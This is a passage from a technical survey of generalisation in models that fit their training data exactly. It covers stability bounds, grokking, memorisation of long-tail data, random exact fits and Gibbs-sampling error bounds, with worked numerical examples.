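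Their other theorem bounds the loss itself. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most M, and near the minimisers its length is at least α times the distance to the nearest one. Let f_out minimise the loss on the new sample and lie near the minimisers for the training sample. Then there is a training minimiser f_in whose loss on the new sample exceeds the lowest possible by at most

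(M/2α²) ‖∇L(S, f_out) − ∇L(S′, f_out)‖².

The proof takes f_in to be the training minimiser closest to f_out. The excess loss is at most M/2 times the squared distance between them, and the training gradient at f_out bounds that distance.

Raginsky and Recht note that if there are several minimisers, this result guarantees only that at least one of them does well on the new sample. This is a serious limit for interpolating learners. If some model fits both samples exactly, we can use it as f_out. Both gradients are zero there, so the theorem guarantees only that some exact fit to the training data has zero loss on the new data, which we had already assumed. In the plane example with training measurement (1, 0), new measurement (0.96, 0.28) and new label 1.24, that model is (1, 1). The theorem does not determine whether training returns (1, 1), the minimum-norm fit (1, 0) with loss 0.0784,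 or (1, −1) with loss 0.3136. The same guarantee holds for a network large enough to fit the random training labels and the true test labels together, although training on random labels never finds such a model.

### Data that single neurons can isolate

We also need to know which exact fits training can reach. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the step size η to narrow these down. Near a minimum, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ by |1 − ηλ|. If λ exceeds 2/η, the distance grows at every step, so gradient descent cannot settle there. Large steps therefore rule out sharply curved minima. Experiments by Cohen and colleagues had shown that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η.

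For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, this condition limits a weighted path norm. If training inputs have length at most R and ℓ is half the mean squared training error, every stable solution satisfies

Σ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2ℓ).

The weight gₖ depends only on the training inputs and the position of the neuron's bend. It is large if many training inputs lie on both sides of the bend, and very small if the neuron responds to only one training input.

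Inputs on a sphere are the worst case, because a single neuron can separate any one of them from the rest. Suppose there are n = 10,000 distinct inputs of length 1 with labels 1 or −1, and the network gives each its own neuron. In our calculation, each neuron adds at most √2/n² to the weighted norm, so together they add at most about 0.00014. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on this norm is 9.5, so it does not prevent memorisation. Liang and colleagues prove that such a network has curvature of at most 1.0003, which makes it stable for every step size up to 1.999, whatever the labels are.

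Inputs that fill a space of low dimension are much harder to isolate. If they lie in a union of m-dimensional balls in a space of much higher dimension, the difference between in-sample and out-of-sample loss is at most about n^(−1/(2m+4)) for every stable solution with bounded predictions. The rate depends on m, not on the number of input features. The bound shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 256 times as much data for m = 2 and nearly 17 million times as much for m = 10. Liang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data agreed with the dependence on m.

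Like D, this measure of how easily neurons can isolate the data depends only on the inputs. The theorem also holds for random labels, for which out-of-sample loss cannot be small. With enough low-dimensional data, a stable solution therefore cannot fit noisy labels exactly, so the theorem accounts for an exact fit's good predictions only when there is little noise. It may also explain why the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random pixels sooner than random labels on real photographs, since images of random pixels lie farther apart from one another.

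### A dimension computed from learned features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, study the trained network itself. The outputs of a layer's neurons, the layer's features, form a vector for every training example. If these vectors vary noticeably in only a few directions, the layer has a small effective dimension, even if it has thousands of neurons. For fully connected networks, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Li and Xu bound the gap between test and training loss by

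√( (1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) × (effective dimension of the features entering layer l) ),

where dₗ is the width of layer l and the sum runs over all layers. They call the full version of this sum the Riemannian dimension. The proven bound requires the average behaviour of the features on new data as well as on the training sample. A version that uses the training sample alone needs an extra condition, that new data vary in nearly the same directions, and Li and Xu leave open how to verify it.

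They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and residual networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10. ResNets are a type of convolutional network that the theorem does not cover. We added the last column, which gives the square root of the ratio of the dimension to the number of training images.

| Network | Weights | Test error minus training error | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
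| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 2.1% | 64 million | 33 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 1.9% | 53 million | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 2.1% | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.5% | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 6.4% | 5.2 million | 10 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 5.8% | 2.6 million | 7 |

The effective dimension falls as the networks grow, while measures that count weights rise. The test error also falls for the ResNets, but on MNIST it fluctuates without a trend. The values in the last column are far above 1, so the bound does not guarantee anything about the error rate of any of these networks. In the largest ResNet, the effective dimension of most layers is zero, even for the input images. The images vary, but the calculation multiplies the features by the weight norms of later layers, and the products fall below the chosen precision.

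### Grokking

Further training can also improve generalisation after a network fits its training data exactly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small data sets generated by a rule, such as part of the table for a modular arithmetic operation. Some networks fitted every training example while doing no better than chance on the entries left out of training. Much later in training, their accuracy on those entries rose to 100%. Networks trained on smaller sets needed more training to generalise.

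The spring example can show the same delay. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 10, −10), with step size 0.25 and a penalty of 0.001 on the squared norm. The training errors fall to 1% of their initial size within about 30 steps, leaving the model close to 0.5 + 11t − 9t². At half a kilogram it predicts 3.75 decimetres, but the true length is 1.5. The part of the model that is zero at both training inputs shrinks only through the penalty, by a factor of 0.99975 per step. It takes about 18,400 steps to fall to 1%, and the training loss stays almost zero while the prediction moves to 1.25.

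*Omnigrok* (2022) gives a similar explanation for networks. It finds that training loss is low at all large weight norms but test loss is not, so a network that starts with large weights fits the training data quickly but takes longer to reach the weight norms where test loss is also low. The paper also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and the set-up less usual.

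A smaller norm helps only if it is the right norm for the problem. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* proves this for noiseless linear regression with far more features than examples and few nonzero coefficients. The learner minimises a norm that splits the coefficients into a sum of two parts, chosen to minimise a weighted total of the sum of absolute values in one part and the largest absolute value in the other. A parameter sets the relative weight of the two terms. On one side of a threshold in this parameter, the learner recovers the true coefficients. On the other side, it finds many small coefficients of similar size, and its error is as large as that of always predicting zero. The learner fits the training data exactly on both sides, so a slight change in the norm can determine whether an exact fit generalises.

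### When memorising helps

In these examples, a learner memorises before it learns the rule or instead of learning it. For rare cases, memorising may be the only way to learn. In Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), an algorithm memorises an example's label if its model predicts that label after training on the full sample but is unlikely to do so after training without that example. Feldman argues that many data sets consist of a few common types and a long tail of rare ones, and that an algorithm must memorise labels in the tail to come close to the best possible error.

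Suppose a fifth of all images belong to 2,000 rare types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and its own label, 1 or −1. In a sample of 10,000 images, about 37% of these types appear exactly once, and those types make up 7.4% of new images. A learner that stores the label of each single example classifies these new images correctly, while one that does not store it has to guess, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error. Storing is still better than guessing even if one label in ten is wrong. The learner cannot distinguish a rare type from a single mislabelled image, so it stores the wrong labels too.

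A new image of a rare type is close to the stored one, so D in the bound is small, and if the labels agree, the norm need not increase much. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases also helps with new combinations of rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets, and that memorising does harm when many labels are wrong.

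*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when one model can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it. The inputs are Gaussian vectors. Most labels follow a linear rule, and a fraction ε are random "facts". During training the facts look exactly like label noise, but the model has to return the correct labels when given the same inputs again.

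Farné and colleagues calculate the errors for large samples. In their main example, 10% of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input feature. The lowest possible error on the rule is 20.1%, and ridge regression with the best penalty reaches 20.8%, whether it uses the inputs directly or through a kernel. A linear model at that penalty does not store the facts, but a nonlinear kernel can, because the built-in penalty that Liang and Rakhlin found still allows an exact fit to the training labels.

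How well the exact fit predicts depends on the size of that penalty. From the formulas of Farné and colleagues, we calculate that the best total penalty in this setting is 0.94. The kernel of a wide network with ReLU neurons has a built-in penalty of 0.36, and its exact fit has an error of 21.2% on the rule. With erf neurons, whose activation function is smoother, the penalty is 0.09 and the error is 22.1%. A kernel with a built-in penalty of 0.94 would store every fact and match the best ridge regression on the rule. In experiments based on CIFAR-10, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off between learning the rule and storing the facts, and networks that learned their own features largely avoided it.

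### Language models

Farné and colleagues cite language models as a case where both abilities matter, since a model has to learn that verbs take "-ed" in the past tense and also store exceptions such as "went". A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so zero loss would require giving every correct word a probability of 1.

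Pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text, cannot reach zero loss. Documents begin with different words after the same empty context, so no model can give every first word probability 1, but this adds little to the average loss because it affects only the first word. Storage is a tighter limit, because a model that fits the labels exactly must hold at least as much information as remains unpredictable in them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each and trains on 15 trillion words, each with two bits that no rule can predict. An exact fit would need 30 trillion bits, but the weights hold only 16 trillion. Pretraining also usually passes over most of the text only once or a few times. During a single pass, the model predicts each word before training on it, so the recorded loss is close to an out-of-sample loss, like the running errors in the averaged form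 of the bound.

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with reference answers. Ten thousand such examples take up a tiny part of a large model's storage, so repeated passes can bring their loss close to zero if each question appears with only one answer. The theory of exact fits may therefore apply to fine-tuning, but it does not describe pretraining.

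## Exact fits drawn at random

Gradient descent finds one particular exact fit, and most explanations so far depend on which one it finds. If almost all exact fits predicted well, the training method would hardly matter. Guess and check tests this by redrawing all of a model's weights at random until the model fits every training example. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict well take up far more space than those that predict badly, so guess and check would usually return a good model.

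The worst exact fit of a given norm can be as bad as the sample-dependent bound allows, but a typical one may be much better. In the earlier example in the plane, with new label 1.24, the exact fits with squared norm at most 2 are the vectors (1, t) with t between −1 and 1, and their loss is 0.0784(1 − t)². The worst loss is 0.314 and the average over t is 0.105. The average is a third of the worst loss but a third more than the minimum-norm interpolator's loss of 0.0784.

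With many features, the gap between the worst exact fit and a random one is wider, because a random change to the fit spreads over many directions, few of which matter for new inputs. In the weak-feature model with 10,000 training inputs and a total weak variance of 100, the worst exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum added 0.21 to the out-of-sample loss. By our calculation, a random exact fit of the same norm adds about 0.002 if there are a million weak features.

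### Experiments on small image sets

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess and check to train LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network labelled every training image correctly, then tested it on 10,000 other images. They used only 2 to 32 training images because the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the size of the training set. A model that labelled 32 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in four billion tries.

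Chiang and colleagues found weights for this network that classified every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, so exact fits that generalise badly do exist. Random exact fits still predicted about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the researchers rescaled each network's weights and compared only networks with similar training loss. Without that restriction, SGD would have done much better, because most of the random fits had high loss.

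Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the similarity to the starting weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method, random exact fits averaged 82.8% test accuracy, and SGD averaged 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1. Weights of that size produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. SGD reached 96.3% when it started from the smaller weights that are standard in practice. Smaller weights did not improve the random exact fits, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change how these networks classify.

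The architecture therefore accounts for part of the accuracy, since 82.8% is far better than chance, but SGD improves it considerably. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks were more accurate when trained by SGD, while the accuracy of the random fits stayed about the same. Deeper networks were less accurate with both methods.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question in a model simple enough for proofs. The learner has to recover a matrix W from a few linear measurements, each a weighted sum of W's entries. It represents W as a product of d matrices with inner dimension k, which is a network of depth d and width k without activation functions. In the experiments, the true matrix was 5 × 5 with rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row, and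 the learner had 15 measurements from which to recover the 25 entries.

As the width grows, guess and check provably becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide factorisation with random weights, the entries of the product behave like independent normal variables. The 15 measurements then give no information about the other 10 directions, which stay random.

The same thing happens in linear regression. If we draw p coefficients from a normal distribution with variance s² and keep only exact fits to n noiseless labels, we get the minimum-norm interpolator plus independent normal noise of variance s² in each of the p − n free directions. With 200 features of variance 1, 100 examples, true coefficients w with ‖w‖² = 1, and s² = 1/200, the minimum-norm fit has an expected loss of 0.5. The random fit has an expected loss of 1, the same as always predicting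 zero.

Greater depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so most deep factorisations that fit the measurements are close to the true matrix. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad fit falls in inverse proportion to depth. With linear and tanh activations, gradient descent from small weights generalised well at every width and depth they tried.

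This theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one, which is the kind of matrix that deep random products tend to produce. That may be why its conclusion about depth differs from the results of Peleg and Hein, since there is no reason to expect their image classes to match what deep random networks compute. The width theorem also fixes a tolerance for the training loss in advance, so it does not rule out that a much stricter one would help at any given width.

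### When a random exact fit has zero error

With enough noiseless data, an exact fit drawn at random can generalise perfectly, even in a model with many spare parameters. Each label gives an equation that the parameters must satisfy, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. In three-dimensional space, for example, one equation leaves a surface and two leave a curve.

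Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a theorem based on this count. They assume that a fixed model, the teacher, produces the labels without noise, and that the learner's model, the student, can reproduce the teacher exactly. Both must be analytic functions, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. Networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not. The inputs must also come from a distribution with a density.

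Let p be the number of student parameters, and q the dimension of the true parameter set, which contains every parameter vector that makes the student equal to the teacher. After n examples, the exact fits outside this set have dimension at most p − n. The true set keeps its dimension q, because its members fit every example. Once

n ≥ p − q + 1,

the wrong fits have a lower dimension than the right ones. They then take up none of the volume, just as a curve takes up none of the area of a surface. A random exact fit equals the teacher everywhere, with probability 1.

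In linear regression with p coefficients, only one vector reproduces the teacher, so q = 0 and the threshold is p + 1. This adds nothing to what we know, since p independent inputs already determine the coefficients. The theorem does not apply when there are more features than examples.

Extra parameters don't raise the threshold if they add as many dimensions to the true set as to the model. A linear rule with 10 inputs and a constant term has 11 parameters, so the threshold is 12. Inserting a layer of 1,000 linear neurons, each with its own constant term, increases the number of parameters to 12,001, but the network still computes only linear functions. Matching the teacher imposes 11 equations on these parameters, so q = 11,990 and the threshold is still 12. Yoshida and colleagues prove that, for linear networks of any depth that are wide enough to contain the teacher, the threshold is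 at most one more than the number of teacher parameters.

With nonlinear neurons, the extra parameters do increase the number of examples needed, though by less than their number suggests. For 10 inputs, a teacher with 5 hidden neurons and a student with 1,000, the theorem gives a threshold of at most 1,057 examples, although the student has 12,001 parameters.

The count also shows why guess and check fails for wide matrix factorisations. For a 5 × 5 matrix and a width of at least 8, we calculate a threshold of 26 measurements, but Alexander and colleagues used only 15.

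In practice, training stops at a small positive loss, where volume matters more than dimension. Yoshida and colleagues show that parameters within a distance ε of an exact fit have an error of order ε² with probability 1 − O(ε), but the constant may be large. They drew 1,000 random fits with training loss below 0.01 for linear networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, and test loss was low above the predicted threshold. For LeNet on MNIST, guess and check would have taken too much computation, so they used Adam instead and had to estimate q from 30,000 trained networks. The result agreed with the theorem, but this experiment separates the model's effect from the optimiser's less cleanly.

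### How many exact classifiers are good?

Below the threshold, exact fits differ from one another, so we can ask what fraction of them reaches a given error. Chen and El Alaoui answer this in *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) for linear classifiers with d features and n examples, where n/d is a small constant. In one of their two models, the classes are two Gaussian clouds whose centres stay a fixed distance apart as d grows. Almost all the exact classifiers have nearly the same error, and the fraction that reaches any other error is about e^(−cd), where c depends on that error.

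Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, and the class centres are two standard deviations apart. The best classifier gets 16% of new inputs wrong. We calculate from Chen and El Alaoui's formulas that the typical exact classifier gets about 47% wrong, barely better than guessing. The minimum-norm interpolator of the labels 1 and −1 gets about 39% wrong, and fewer than one exact classifier in 10¹⁰⁰ does as well.

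The guarantee holds only when n/d is small enough, and the proof gives no explicit limit. In simulations with 3,000 features, gradient descent on the logistic loss and a second efficient method both beat the typical classifier for every n/d from 0.01 to 1.

These results qualify a claim by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney, who argued in 2021 that good classifiers are abundant among exact fits. Chen and El Alaoui found that the earlier analysis implicitly assumed the distance between the class centres grows with the number of features. Under that assumption, the typical exact fit is good. With a fixed distance and few examples, good exact fits are rare and the training method has to find one.

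### From volume to an error bound

The probability P that a single random draw fits the training sample gives a bound on the error of the draws that fit. A model that gets more than a fraction t of new inputs wrong fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). On average over samples, draws that fit the sample but have an error above t therefore make up less than e^(−tn) of all draws. If P is much larger than this, most of the draws that fit have an error of at most t. Apart from small corrections, the error of a random exact fit is usually at most ln(1/P)/n.

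If one random draw in e⁵⁰⁰ fits all 10,000 training examples, the bound on the error is about 5%. With random labels in two classes, any given model fits all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the bound is about 69% or more, which is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use an argument of this kind for ReLU networks whose weights vary continuously within a fixed range. Buzaglo and colleagues had used one in 2024 for weights with finitely many possible values. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d reproduces the labels. In a large network of width W and depth D, w neurons in each layer can copy the small network, while very negative constant terms switch off the others. The weights leading out of the switched-off neurons can take any value because they have no effect. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights need particular values,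 or about one in a hundred if w is 10 and W is 1,000.

The weights that matter must also be able to vary slightly, or the set of such networks would have zero volume. Small changes can grow from layer to layer, which adds a factor of d. The probability that a prediction misses by more than a chosen tolerance is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, even though the random draw isn't weighted towards small networks.

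Wrong labels make the volume of exact fits much smaller. To fit m labels that an adversary has changed by a limited amount, Madhow and Wang add to the small network a narrow part that corrects its output at those inputs only. This increases the bound by about Wdm/n, so with a width W of 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper result for networks whose inputs, weights and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. A teacher network produces the labels, and noise flips a fraction ε of them. A network needs about nH bits to store which labels are flipped, where H = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). If P is about 2^(−nH), the volume argument limits the error to t, where (1 − t)ⁿ = 2^(−nH), so t = 1 − 2^(−H). For ε = 0.1, H is 0.47 and the limit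 is 28%. Harel and colleagues prove this limit for arbitrary noise.

If the label flips are independent of the inputs, the expected error of a random exact fit tends to 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% for ε = 0.1. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same limit, so overfitting is tempered. At 18% error, the random network disagrees with the teacher on about 10% of new inputs, which matches the share of flipped labels in its training set.

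The result allows networks with far more weights than examples, but the number of neurons must be much smaller than the number of examples, n. The proof also requires at least 16 layers, each wider than n^(3/4). For a million examples, that means at least about half a million neurons, and the correction term is still too large for the theorem to be informative.

### Gibbs sampling

The volume P is usually too small to measure by guess and check. Gibbs sampling instead approaches the exact fits gradually. It draws weights with probability proportional to their original density times e^(−βL), where L is the training loss. At β = 0 the data have no effect, and as β grows the draws concentrate on the weights with the lowest training loss.

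Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, bound the error of such draws using only training data. Let Z(β) be the average of e^(−βL) over the original distribution. Gibbs sampling makes weights with zero training loss 1/Z(β) times as likely as they were originally. As β increases, ln(1/Z(β)) rises at a rate equal to the average training loss of the draws at that β. So ln(1/Z(β)) equals the area A under the curve of average training loss from 0 to β. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a draw with zero training loss has an expected loss of at most

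2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 8,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an area of 392 gives a bound of 10%. If zero loss means an exact fit, A tends to ln(1/P) as β grows, so the main term is twice that of the volume argument.

The area differs between true and random labels even when the final training loss does not. A large network can fit both, but it fits true labels at much smaller β. Maurer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 8,000 MNIST images, labelled by whether the digit was at most 4. With true labels, the training error fell from 50% at β = 0 to 17% at β = 500 and 10% at β = 1,000. They ran the same network on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, where the error fell more slowly at first. On both datasets, the bound for true labels stayed just above the test error. With random labels, the training error fell to about 10% or less at β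 = 64,000, while the bound stayed above 50%, the true error rate.

The values for random labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because Maurer and colleagues used them to calibrate the bound. They could not draw exact Gibbs samples, so they used gradient steps with added noise. Known guarantees for this method would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷ even under generous assumptions. They therefore multiplied the area by the smallest factor that brings the bound for random labels up to 50%, and applied the same factor to the true labels. This factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10. The calibration makes the bound correct for random labels, so the independent test is how well the bound for true labels matches the test error.

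The bounds were looser on the full MNIST data set with all ten digits. They were somewhat lower than those in the last column, which are the lowest that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained for the same architectures with a special training objective and a prior (the original distribution of the weights) chosen without using the data.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound | Earlier bound, prior chosen without data |
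|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.2% | 3.4% | 24.7% | 31.6% |
| Convolutional | 0.3% | 1.8% | 20.3% | 21.7% |

Maurer and colleagues only sketch a theoretical justification for the calibration, and it covers only linear regression with a Gaussian prior in the limit of large β. For neural networks, the calibrated figures are therefore estimates, not guarantees.
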